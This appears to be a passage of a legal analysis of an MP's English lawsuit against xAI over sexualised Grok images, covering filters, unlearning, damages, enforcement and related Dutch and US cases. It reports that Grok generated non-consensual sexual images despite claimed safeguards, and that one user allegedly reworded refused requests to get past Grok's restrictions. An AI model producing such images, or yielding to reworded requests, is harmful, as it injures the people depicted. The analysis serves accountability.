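xAI could catch more of these images by accepting looser matches, but Grok would then refuse more pictures of other people. CCDH estimated that Grok posted about 4.6 million images in 11 days. If each contained one face and the software wrongly matched one in 100,000 to Asato, Grok would have blocked about 46 pictures of other people, or roughly four a day. That seems a tolerable price. At one in 1,000, it would have blocked 4,600.

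Privacy is the larger drawback. xAI would need to store a template of Asato's face, which is biometric data and so belongs to the special category that Article 9 protects. She could consent to that, though she would be giving the company she is suing a permanent record of her face. The bigger problem is that the software has to create a template of each face it checks, including those of people who have never heard of her. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2019), the High Court held that police cameras with facial recognition processed the biometric data of every passer-by they scanned, even if the system found no match and deleted the data almost immediately.

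xAI would therefore need a lawful basis for scanning them all. British law allows some use of special category data to prevent unlawful acts, but the company could reasonably argue that one person's claim doesn't justify searching everybody's pictures. It could reduce the intrusion by checking faces only after another filter had marked a request or an image as sexualised. This would suit a narrow order. It would not work for an order against all manipulated images, because Grok would then have to check every edit that showed a face.

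YouTube introduced a comparable system for its creators in October 2025. Creators who sign up provide an identity document and a short video of their face, and the software looks for that face in other people's videos. They can ask YouTube to remove a fake. This suggests that face matching is practical on a very large service. However, YouTube's system leaves the decision to people after the video is online, whereas Asato wants Grok to stop the picture before anyone sees it.

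### Checking the finished image

xAI could also screen each image or video just before Grok posts it. This has an advantage over checking only the user's words, because it can catch details that Grok added itself. If Asato's lawyers are right that nobody requested the lifted clothing in the video, a filter on the user's prompt could not have spotted it.

Output filters are best at recognising nudity and explicit sex. They have more trouble with pictures whose meaning depends on context, like a bikini added to a television interview. To catch the chloroform video, software would have to understand a sequence of events, and a nudity filter would not catch the quintuplets. Video also takes more computing power to check, because a single frame may look innocent.

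The filter would block some harmless images too. CCDH's estimates imply that about 1.6 million images from the 11 days were not sexualised. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of those, users would lose about 16,000 images. Adding face matching would greatly reduce that number, because the system would refuse only images that appeared to be sexualised and to show Asato.

The simplest change might be for a judge to order xAI to remove or qualify the lines in Grok's system prompt that lift restrictions on sexual content. This would cost xAI almost nothing and might make Grok less likely to produce sexual images. But the result would still depend on how the model interpreted each request, so xAI would need other safeguards as well.

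### Removing her from the trained model

xAI could fairly easily follow an order not to train future models on Asato's data, at least for pictures labelled with her name. To find unlabelled ones, it would again have to search its training images for her face.

Existing models are much harder to change. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, so there is no separate file on Asato that an engineer could delete. xAI could remove her pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but that would be extraordinarily expensive to do for one person. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning or concept erasure, that alter a finished model so that it no longer produces images of a particular person or thing.

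In *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested several of these methods on a common type of image generator. They found that a model could appear to have lost a concept when tested with text, while other tests showed that it still retained it. The results may not carry over to Grok, because xAI has described Aurora, the image model it introduced in 2024, as a different type. But they suggest that a judge should be wary of a promise that xAI had "erased" Asato.

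*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, explains a more basic limitation. Removing information from a model may not prevent certain outputs, because the model can combine the information it still has with whatever a user gives it. In Asato's situation, a model trained without any images of her could still put her in a bikini if somebody supplied her photograph.

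Erasing her data would therefore offer little protection for the effort. It could stop Grok from generating images of her based on its training data, but it would do little about edited photographs, which seem to account for much of the abuse. Training on her data is a reasonable complaint in its own right, but a judge who wanted to prevent more images would do better to focus on what Grok accepts and publishes.

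### How many images would get through?

The number of requests for fake images of Asato is not public. Suppose users made 1,000 requests over several years, and each had the same chance of getting past xAI's safeguards.

| Share of attempts missed | Images expected to get through | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | About 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | About 10% |

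A system that stopped 99% of attempts would be much better than the one Reuters tested in January, when Grok produced a sexualised image for most of the reporters' requests. But it would still almost certainly fail at some point. If the judge had ordered xAI never to publish such an image, the company would then be in breach even though its system was quite good.

Combining safeguards blocks more images. If two filters each missed 5% of attempts and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.25%, so two or three images would get through in 1,000 attempts instead of 50. In practice their errors overlap, because a dark or blurred picture may get past both.

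These figures support an order that sets out several safeguards, an agreed test and a deadline for removing any images that get through. The order should include quick removal because victims have had so much trouble getting images taken down, as Audibert told Computer Weekly. Asato may think this too lenient, since she has said that later removal does not undo the damage. But she could enforce it more easily than a promise to block every image, because a judge can check whether xAI ran the test and met the deadline.

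### What if xAI disobeyed?

Disobeying a court order is contempt of court. The High Court can impose an unlimited fine on a company and seize its assets, and it can send a director responsible for the breach to prison for up to two years. Asato would have to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, the same standard as in a criminal trial. Another reason to word the order precisely is that judges will not punish somebody for misunderstanding an ambiguous one.

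xAI probably would not escape by saying that no employee chose to publish the image. A company can be in contempt because of what its staff do at work, even against its instructions, and it need not have intended to break the order. A judge would still have to decide how that principle applies to software. If Grok got past safeguards that the order itself had approved, a heavy fine would be unlikely.

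Enforcement would be easiest against money or property that X.AI LLC has in England, but the published reports do not identify any. SpaceX sells Starlink internet service in Britain, and X operates there too. But companies in the same group are separate legal persons, so a court could not simply make Starlink pay xAI's fine. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges can ignore that separation only in very limited circumstances, chiefly when somebody uses a company to evade an existing legal duty.

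An American director who stayed away from England would have little reason to fear prison. The High Court could still put pressure on xAI, for example by refusing to hear some of its applications until the company complied with the order.

Asato also needs an order that covers requests from abroad. In Minnesota, xAI changed Grok according to where its users were. If it did the same in Britain, somebody in Texas could still ask for a picture of Asato that her constituents would see on X. English judges can order a defendant before them to act in other countries, but they use that power cautiously, and xAI would say that British data protection law does not cover every request typed in America.

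### Would American courts help?

Asato probably could not get an order to redesign Grok enforced in California, where xAI is based. The state's statute for recognising foreign judgments covers awards of money, but not fines or other penalties. She might be able to use it to collect damages, but not to enforce the order or a fine for contempt. She could ask an American judge to enforce the order out of respect for a foreign court, but judges have wide discretion to refuse, and xAI would object on free speech grounds.

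The SPEECH Act, a federal statute from 2010, could also make an English judgment harder to enforce in the United States. Congress passed it to stop people from using foreign libel judgments against American writers and publishers. Its definition of defamation includes similar claims that false speech has caused emotional distress. Asato's lawyers could reply that her claim concerns the use of her data and an intrusion on her privacy, whether or not anyone believed the images. But xAI has a decent argument that fake pictures fall within the definition. If a judge agreed, Asato would have to show that English law gave xAI as much protection for speech as American law, or that an American court would have held the company liable on the same facts.

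xAI might not even wait for her to ask. In 2017, after Canada's Supreme Court had ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide, Google persuaded a federal court in California to block enforcement of the order in the United States. The judge relied on section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. xAI would have more trouble using that precedent, because Grok generates its pictures itself.

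xAI has already used free speech arguments against regulation of the same technology. On 2 October it persuaded a federal appeals court to halt the Minnesota law while its case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That suspension is temporary, and the law bans certain tools, whereas Asato's order would concern one woman. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 also made it a crime to publish some intimate deepfakes without consent, so an American judge would not necessarily object to Asato's aims. An order limited to sexualised images would have a better chance than one that also banned jokes about quintuplets.

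The threat of penalties may matter more than whether a foreign court would recognise the order. The Minnesota law allows fines of up to $500,000 for each violation, and xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in the state because it was worried about the fines, MPR News (2026) reported. xAI said this while arguing that the law was unconstitutional. A large fine from an English court might have a similar effect if xAI wants to keep selling Grok in Britain, even if no American court would enforce it.

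## What compensation could she and other claimants receive?

Asato could receive £20,000 to £50,000 if she wins over the chloroform video and some of the bikini pictures, judging by what English courts have awarded for real intimate images. No English court has yet assessed damages for a fabricated one, so the estimate is rough. She could get more if she proved that the images had caused her a psychiatric illness, but published accounts of her case don't mention one. Other victims could sue too, but each would have to prove her own harm. English law makes it very hard for one person to claim money on behalf of thousands.

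### What the privacy damages would cover

JURIST reports that Asato wants damages, including aggravated damages, as well as compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR and a declaration.

In a privacy claim, damages can compensate for the loss of privacy or autonomy itself, as well as for distress. Mr Justice Mann established this in 2015 in *Gulati v MGN*, in which eight people sued the publisher of the *Daily Mirror* for hacking their voicemail. MGN said it should pay only for the distress it had caused. The judge disagreed, pointing out that someone who died before discovering the hacking, or who wasn't upset by it, would then get nothing. According to the Inner Temple Library's *Gulati v MGN Ltd* (2015), damages can also cover harm to a person's dignity, as long as the award for distress has not already covered it.

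This suits Asato, because her main objection is that nobody asked for her consent. The amounts in *Gulati* are a less useful guide. Mann awarded each claimant between £72,500 and £260,250, about £1.2 million in total, according to 5RB's *Mann J awards 'very substantial' damages to Claimants*, and MGN lost its appeal. But the Court of Appeal's *MGN v Gulati & Ors* (2015) records that journalists had listened to most of the claimants' messages at least twice a day for several years. Mann also made separate awards for the hacking and for most of the articles, because the wrongs spanned a long time. Grok's images of Asato appeared as part of one trend in January, so a judge would be more likely to award a single sum.

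Aggravated damages compensate for extra distress caused by the defendant's conduct, and are not a punishment. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), a High Court case about a woman whose partner secretly filmed her naked, Mrs Justice Thornton identified three aggravating features. The man had posted a photograph of the woman's face beside the naked images, appeared to have made money from them, and ignored the lawsuit, so she could not find out how far the images had spread.

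Asato can point to xAI's financial interest, because it had put Grok's image tools on X behind a subscription about two days before the first images of her appeared. She can also complain that xAI left some of the images online after she objected. X's repeated refusals to remove them would probably be her best example, but she would have to show that xAI was responsible for how X handled complaints. Musk's comment on 9 January that the UK wanted "any excuse for censorship", which Computer Weekly quotes, adds little because it was about the government. Any increase in compensation is likely to be small. Thornton allowed only a modest one because the woman's psychiatric injury already reflected much of the same behaviour.

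### What she must prove under data protection law

Article 82 of the UK GDPR entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage", including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation, but not for a breach that causes no damage.

*Lloyd v Google*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, is the best-known authority for this. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued Google over the same Safari tracking as in *Vidal-Hall*. He claimed on behalf of more than four million iPhone users and suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. He didn't try to show that any of them had lost money or been distressed, arguing that losing control of their data was enough. The court held that each person would have to prove damage or distress.

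*Lloyd* was about the Data Protection Act 1998, and the judges expressly did not consider the GDPR, but English courts have taken the same approach under the newer law. In November 2025 the High Court repeated that a breach "does not itself amount to 'damage'", in a passage quoted on vLex's page for *Michael Farley v Paymaster (1836) Ltd (Trading as Equiniti)*.

The Court of Appeal held in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) that a claimant's distress does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A pension administrator had posted the benefit statements of hundreds of Sussex police officers to their old addresses. The officers feared that criminals might get hold of their details, although only 14 had an arguable case that anyone had opened the envelope. The judges held that a person who claims for fear of what might happen must show that the fear was "well-founded", and they sent the claims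 back for a court to check individually.

Asato should meet this test easily for the video, since Grok published it and she has described how it affected her. *Farley* matters more to people with weaker claims. A woman who was merely annoyed by a bikini picture could still sue, though she might not recover much. But a woman who only suspects that somebody privately used the Grok app to create an undressed image of her would need a good reason for her suspicion.

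Asato cannot be compensated twice for the same distress, even if xAI broke both privacy and data protection law. The officers in *Farley* who claimed no injury to their health first asked for £2,000 each for misuse of private information and between about £1,065 and £2,606 for the data breach. They later reduced this to £1,250 for both. The data protection claim would therefore add money mainly for images that fail the privacy test, such as the kitchen scene. It probably wouldn't add much. Privacy Laws & Business' *Paying compensation under UK data protection law* notes that British courts tend to make low awards for data breaches.

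### What courts have awarded for real images

*FGX* and the High Court's *AXB v Hossam Metwally* (2023) are the most useful recent cases about intimate images. The table also includes three other privacy cases about people's sex lives. The sums exclude compensation for financial losses.

| Case | What the defendant did | Damages for psychiatric illness? | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosley v News Group* (2008) | Published secretly filmed pictures of a sex party in a national newspaper | No | £60,000 |
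| *Bull v Desporte* (2019) | Described her sex life with a lottery winner in a book; 100 copies distributed | No | £10,000 |
| *Reid v Price* (2020) | Showed intimate footage of her former husband to many people | No | £25,000 |
| *FGX v Gaunt* (2023) | Secretly filmed his partner naked and put the images on a pornographic site | Yes | £60,000 |
| *AXB v Metwally* (2023) | Secretly filmed a patient undressing at his clinic; no evidence that he published it | Yes | £38,000 |

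Much of the award in *FGX* reflects the woman's chronic post-traumatic stress disorder, which had permanently changed her personality. Thornton started from the guidelines that judges use for personal injuries, which then suggested £23,150 to £59,860 for a moderately severe case, and put the woman near the top of that range. The patient in *AXB* also had post-traumatic stress disorder but received less, mainly because the doctor had apparently kept the footage to himself and because she was likely to recover with treatment.

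*Reid* is closer to Asato's case in some ways. Alex Reid and Katie Price were both celebrities, and Reid had no medical evidence of psychiatric harm. The judge thought the claim was worth "at least £25,000", but Reid had limited it to that amount because Price was bankrupt and a larger claim would have meant a higher court fee. Thornton therefore called the award "a floor not a ceiling". Adjusted for inflation to late 2023, it was worth about £32,000.

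*Mosley* is the strongest precedent for a higher figure, since the £60,000 awarded in 2008 would be worth around £100,000 today. But in that case, the *News of the World*'s editors chose to expose something that really happened to a national readership.

A claimant can also recover money she has spent, or will have to spend, because of the wrong. The woman in *FGX* received another £37,041.61 for such losses, including £21,600 to pay a company to remove the images from the internet. Published accounts don't mention any financial loss in Asato's case.

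### Does a fake image earn less?

Damages for loss of privacy should probably be lower for a fake image than for a real one, but damages for distress need not be. Courts consider what the information was, how significant it was as private information and how its disclosure affected the victim. A fabricated picture looks less serious on the first two points, because visitors to the pornographic site in *FGX* saw the woman's real body, while X users saw Asato's face on an invented one. xAI will also repeat that the images it left online are obvious fakes.

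A fake image can harm the victim as much as a real one. The woman in *FGX* became ill largely because she knew that strangers could still look at the pictures, and the victim of a convincing fake can have the same worry. A fake can also show something worse than any real picture of the person, as the chloroform video does. Judges compensate the distress that the particular claimant suffered, even if a tougher person would have minded less, so there is no obvious reason to apply a fixed discount for fakes.

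xAI may quote Asato against herself. In Parliament in January she said that what X users had done to her was "much less than many victims have suffered", according to MoneyAM. But she was talking about being put in a bikini, not about the video. Saying that others had it worse is also not the same as saying that she was unharmed.

The estimate of £20,000 to £50,000 starts from the award in *Reid*, which is worth a little over £30,000 in today's money. A judge might go below that because the scenes never happened. The award could be higher because the video is violent and Grok posted it publicly, but probably not as high as in *FGX* unless Asato has medical evidence. If she won only on a few bikini pictures, £5,000 to £15,000 seems more likely. If she won only on data protection, over the milder images, she might receive a few thousand pounds or less.

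Legal costs could easily exceed any of these amounts. The loser normally pays most of the winner's costs, and xAI could use this to press for a settlement. If a claimant rejects a formal offer and then does no better than that offer at trial, she usually has to pay the costs the defendant incurred from soon after the offer. An offer of money alone would put less pressure on Asato, because she also wants a declaration and an order against xAI.

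### What a declaration would add

A declaration is a court's formal statement of the legal position, in this case that xAI acted unlawfully. It would not entitle Asato to money or require xAI to change Grok.

Asato may still value a declaration more than a modest award. Judges cannot increase damages simply to mark how serious a wrong was, because the Supreme Court ruled that out for private claims in *Lumba* (2011), but they can state its seriousness publicly in a declaration. However, a judge can refuse to make one, and might think it unnecessary if the judgment already explained what xAI had done wrong and ordered the company to pay damages.

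A declaration in Asato's favour would not entitle anyone else to compensation, but other victims could cite the court's reasons in their own claims.

### Can other victims sue together?

When Computer Weekly interviewed Audibert, no victim of Grok's deepfakes had received redress. The "substantial number" of inquiries she mentioned came through AWO's takedown service, so they don't show how many people intend to sue, as some may only want the pictures removed.

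People generally have six years to bring a privacy or data protection claim, so they could sue over the January images until January 2032. They may also not have to go public as Asato did. The women in *FGX* and *AXB* are known only by initials because the law gives victims of voyeurism lifelong anonymity, and judges can protect other privacy claimants' names too.

Suing as a group is harder than suing individually. English law allows a "representative action", in which one person sues for everyone with the "same interest" without first asking them to sign up. Lloyd tried this against Google on behalf of iPhone users and failed because the users had to prove their losses individually. The harm to Grok's victims varies even more. One might have found a single bikini picture that nobody else noticed, while another found a violent video that her colleagues had seen.

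A privacy claim faces the same problem. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), a patient sued on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose hospital records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The Court of Appeal stopped the case because it could not assume that every patient had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records. Parliament has allowed broader actions of this kind for competition law breaches, but the government decided in 2021 not to introduce them for data protection.

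The Supreme Court did suggest a compromise in *Lloyd*. A representative could first ask for a declaration that the company had broken the law, and individuals could then use it to claim their own damages. The first stage is hard to fund, because it produces no money to repay the investors who usually finance such cases.

That leaves claims in which every victim signs up and gives her own evidence, which is laborious. In *Farley*, each of the 474 officers who sued had to provide a schedule describing their reaction. The pension administrator criticised the schedules for repeating stock phrases. About 82 officers, for example, said they were "baffled and frustrated". The Court of Appeal accepted that lawyers had drafted the wording and did not treat it as proof that the feelings were invented.

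Test cases would be more practical. When MGN appealed in *Gulati*, about 70 similar claims had begun and some 50 more people had written to the company. The eight awards gave all of them a basis for negotiating. Asato's case could give Grok's other victims a similar basis, although one award to an MP would be a less reliable guide than eight awards to people with different experiences.

### SpaceX's $350 million reserve

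SpaceX, xAI's parent company, can easily afford to pay Asato. In May, it described Grok's legal risks to investors, according to *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026). On 4 August, a week after Asato's particulars of claim became public, it disclosed that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026).

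An award of £50,000 would be about one five-thousandth of that sum. But the reserve covers the whole group's disputes, including privacy and patent cases as well as those over Grok's deepfakes, so it doesn't show what SpaceX expects to pay Asato, if anything. American accounting rules require a company to reserve money for a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate, so SpaceX may have reserved nothing for a claim it expects to win. The reserve is neither an admission of liability nor a limit on what a court can award.

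But if 10,000 people each won £20,000, xAI would owe £200 million before legal costs, or roughly three-quarters of the reserve.

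## What have courts in other countries done about Grok's images?

A Dutch court has banned xAI from letting Grok undress people living in the Netherlands, but no report up to early December 2026 describes a foreign court ordering the company to compensate anyone for an image. The Dutch judge granted the ban without deciding whether xAI was liable for the images. American judges have mostly ruled on where victims can sue and whether they can stay anonymous. Asato may therefore find xAI's statements in these cases more useful than the rulings.

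### The Dutch ban

The case closest to Asato's was in Amsterdam. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, sued X.AI LLC, the company Asato is suing, along with X Corp. and the Irish company that operates X in Europe. Offlimits first wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026 and had won a ban by 26 March through summary proceedings, in which a judge gives a provisional ruling after a short hearing.

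Offlimits also limited its claims so that a judge could easily grant them, its lawyers explained in the *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026). It asked for an end to the functions that produced the images, but not for damages or the worldwide removal of existing images. Dutch law lets a foundation bring such a claim for a whole group without naming any victims, so nobody had to go public as Asato did.

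The lawyers relied on the right to privacy, the GDPR, the general Dutch law of civil wrongs, the EU's Digital Services Act and the Dutch "portrait right", which lets people object to certain uses of their picture. The judge applied the GDPR to images of real people and the law of civil wrongs to child abuse images, because Grok can make such images of children who do not exist. The judge did not need the other laws. Offlimits had also relied heavily on *Russmedia*, the EU ruling about a false sexual advertisement, but the judge did not discuss it.

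The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) bans xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with a function that wholly or partly undresses people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse images. The two X companies may not offer Grok on X while it breaks the first ban, and the Irish one also may not offer it there while it breaks the second. Each of the three companies must pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day it disobeys the order, up to €10 million.

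If Asato lived in Amsterdam, this order would probably cover the bikini pictures. It might also cover the chloroform video, which shows her with her skirt lifted. It would not cover the picture of her pregnant in a kitchen, which is one reason she has asked for something broader.

xAI could comply with the Dutch order by protecting only Dutch residents, if it found a way to recognise them. Offlimits (2026) announced that the ban applied worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live, which is a sensible practical point but not what the judge ordered. The judge's reasoning about X Corp. is more useful to Asato, who also needs protection from requests typed abroad. Although X Corp. does not offer X in the Netherlands, the judge held that a Dutch person suffers the harm at home even if the picture circulates elsewhere.

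No appeal, compliance dispute or penalty payment had been publicly reported by early December, though there may have been one. A new EU ban specifically on AI nudification tools took effect that month. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce the ones it had. The Amsterdam case is some evidence that enforcement was enough, since the judge relied on existing laws.

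### xAI's defence in Amsterdam

The three companies told the judge that they also wanted to stop non-consensual undressing and child abuse images. They said they had tightened Grok's safeguards against child abuse images on 4 January and those for real people on 20 January. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed such images.

Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made it without checking whether the man had consented. The companies replied that they had tried the same prompts and Grok had refused. The judge was unconvinced, partly because the companies had also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. They had not tested prompts that mentioned a child's age, because the law forbids such tests, so they could not be certain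 what Grok would do with one.

The judge found reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked, and held that the companies had not done enough to dispel that doubt. Offlimits did not have to prove how often the safeguards failed.

xAI also argued that the user generates the image and merely "uses Grok as a tool". This is very close to its position in London. The judge's answer was that it didn't matter for a ban. xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, "irrespective of whether" it is itself liable for them alongside the users.

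The judge's reasoning is not entirely consistent. The judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes companies that carry other people's material, and that xAI might want to cite. But the judge also thought it plausible that the companies were "unlawfully and culpably" contributing to a climate of online abuse, which sounds a lot like liability. This was probably a provisional view, sufficient for a ban but not for damages. Cyprus Mail (2026) described the ruling as one of the first times a judge had considered xAI's responsibility for such tools, which is fair as long as "responsibility" means a duty to prevent the images.

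Two of xAI's own documents could help Asato more directly. One is its European privacy policy, which Offlimits quotes. It names X.AI LLC as the controller of "your personal information" and expressly covers the United Kingdom. The Amsterdam judge relied on that policy in deciding that the court could hear the case. The policy does not settle whether xAI was the controller of Asato's data, because xAI can argue that "your" refers to people who use Grok and not to people in the pictures. But it makes it harder for xAI to argue that Grok's users control the data and that xAI only processes it for them.

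The other document is Grok's terms of service, which give xAI a permanent right to copy, modify, publish and distribute users' content for any purpose. Similar terms counted against Russmedia.

### Does Section 230 protect xAI?

In the United States, much depends on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a stranger posts a lie about someone on X, for example, the victim can normally sue the stranger but not X.

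The protection does not cover a company's own content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a company can both be providers of the same image. A court would have to decide whether xAI was partly responsible for creating a Grok image or only helped the user create it.

The leading case on where to draw that line is *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008), from the federal appeals court that covers California. A website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used the answers to match them. The court held that Section 230 did not protect this, because the website had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. Section 230 did protect the website's comments box, where users could write whatever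 they liked. The judges distinguished companies that contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful from those that only supply "neutral tools".

xAI appears to be in a weak position under that test. A user supplies a photograph of a clothed woman and a short instruction, and Grok generates the undressed body, which is what she objects to. xAI's best reply is that the user asked for that, but this doesn't cover anything Grok added without being asked.

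American courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside it, and the two politicians who wrote the law have said the same. Their comments don't bind judges, but little in the law's wording seems to favour xAI. X has a better claim to protection when one of its users reposts a Grok picture.

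Victims can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the product's design rather than the images. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a speeding car sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed. The appeals court let the case proceed because their claim was about how Snap had designed the app and did not depend on anything a user had posted. This helps explain why plaintiffs suing xAI in America so often describe Grok as a defective product.

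### The American lawsuits

| Who is suing xAI | Main legal arguments | Latest reported ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St Clair, in New York | Dangerous design and public nuisance | In July a judge refused to delay moving her case to Texas |
| Four people in a proposed class action in California | Defective design | In September a judge kept the case in California |
| Three teenagers in another proposed class action in California | Federal law on child abuse images, and defective design | None on liability |
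| The city of Baltimore | Consumer protection | None on liability |

St Clair is a writer and influencer who has a child with Musk. She sued on 15 January 2026, alleging that Grok had altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked or in sexual situations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and that xAI failed to act. Her lawyers argue that Section 230 does not apply because whatever Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation".

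St Clair's public nuisance claim is more unusual. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road, and American lawyers have stretched the idea to cover opioid sales. The claim suits the scale of what Grok did in January but fits her own injury less well, because a private person suing over a public nuisance generally has to show a different kind of harm from everyone else's.

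The courts have not ruled on any of this. In January a judge refused St Clair an emergency order but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant an injunction (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). The same judge asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas. By July the court had decided to send it there, and refused to wait while St Clair asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

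The California case began with people who posted ordinary photographs on X in the first days of January. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes the four claimants. A woman from South Carolina posted a fully clothed picture and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version. A claimant from Ohio counted at least six altered images within two days. A man from New Jersey found two, made from a shirtless photograph. The fourth, also from South Carolina, learned in February that police had arrested her father, who she says used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those images never appeared on X, so her claim would test whether xAI is liable for images Grok makes in private.

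Judge P. Casey Pitts has ruled against xAI on three preliminary points. On 30 July he let the four claimants keep their pseudonyms because they reasonably feared harm and retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. On 28 September he refused to send the case to Texas or pause it while related criminal proceedings continued, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has not decided whether Grok's design was defective, and the claimants cannot represent other victims until he approves the case as a class action.

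The Tennessee teenagers sued in March. They allege that somebody used xAI's technology to turn real photographs of them into sexual abuse images. They rely partly on a federal law that gives victims of such images the right to sue, which the British offences do not give Asato. In another proposed class action, filed on 27 August, an anonymous claimant alleges that xAI also trained Grok on abuse images, according to PCWPlus' *Egy vád szerint a Grok nemcsak generálta a gyermekbántalmazó anyagokat*. If the claimant proves this, xAI could not blame a user, because users do not choose the training data.

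Baltimore's case, also from March, instead accuses xAI and related companies of unfair and deceptive business practices, including presenting Grok and X as safe without properly warning people about the sexualised images. The city does not have to show that any picture contained private information or that xAI was its author. The weakness is that the case is mainly about consumers, and a woman whose picture a stranger altered may never have used Grok.

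### The fight over the terms of service

So far, xAI has put much of its effort into arguing over which court should hear these cases. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, although X's headquarters are in Bastrop, in a different district. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping".

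xAI sued St Clair in that district on the day she sued it, claiming that she had broken X's terms by going to court in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v St Clair* (2026). She also told Fortune (2026) that the terms were irrelevant, because she was suing over images made of her without consent and not over her own use of X. In August xAI asked the Texas court to keep its suit alive.

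St Clair's argument is sensible, because someone who opens an account to post holiday pictures would not expect to be agreeing on where to sue if the company's chatbot makes images of her undressed. But contracts can be very broad, and American courts often enforce a clause about where to sue even if the user never read it.

In California, xAI said that each of the three claimants with X accounts had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and had kept using X. The claimants' lawyers replied that the company had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up page. The New Jersey man had opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes.

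Judges have reached different conclusions on similar facts. According to PPC Land (2026), a California judge held in August that Grok's terms did not bind a user because the sign-up page and chat screen made them too hard to notice. *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (Goldman, 2026) describes a similar October ruling about Grok subscriptions and a New York ruling a week earlier that enforced X's clause against a man who had no lawyer. None of the three cases concerned sexualised images.

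Asato probably won't face this argument. Under the version of X's terms that Offlimits quotes, British users have a contract with X's Irish company, and xAI has already filed a full defence in London.

### xAI sues a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI filed a lawsuit in Texas against Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina. It alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and used Grok to make sexual deepfakes of them. At the time, xAI was also defending lawsuits in which plaintiffs blamed the company for what Grok made (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026; Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026).

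In this complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". xAI may well have chosen the word "neutral" deliberately, since under *Roommates.com* Section 230 protects companies that offer neutral tools. A court that accepted the description would be much closer to giving xAI that protection.

xAI's own account of the facts makes the description harder to accept. According to PCWPlus' *Beperelte egyik felhasználóját az xAI a Grokkal készített deepfake-ek miatt*, xAI says that Grok refused some of Harwood's requests and that he reworded them to get round its restrictions. So xAI had decided which requests Grok should reject, and its software applied those decisions to him. Harwood controlled what he asked for, but xAI had a good deal of control over what he received.

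xAI alleges that Harwood used two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026. In March its lawyers told Offlimits that strict worldwide safeguards for pictures of real people had been in place since 20 January at the latest. If Harwood made any of the images after 20 January, xAI's case against him is evidence that those safeguards could fail.

The lawsuit is partly reasonable, because Harwood did something terrible if the allegations are true, and a company is entitled to act against customers who abuse its service. But a judgment against him would establish only that he broke his contract. It would not clear xAI of responsibility to the people in the pictures.

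xAI's free speech challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban could also complicate a Section 230 defence. If it claims Grok's pictures as its own speech there, it will struggle to tell another court that somebody else provided them.

### What an English judge could use

None of the reported rulings finally decided whether xAI was liable for an image. The Amsterdam judge came closest, provisionally finding that one test video breached the GDPR. The American rulings on transferring cases, pausing them and the use of pseudonyms were procedural, as was the refusal to grant St Clair an emergency order. They offer an English judge almost no guidance on who is responsible for the images of Asato.

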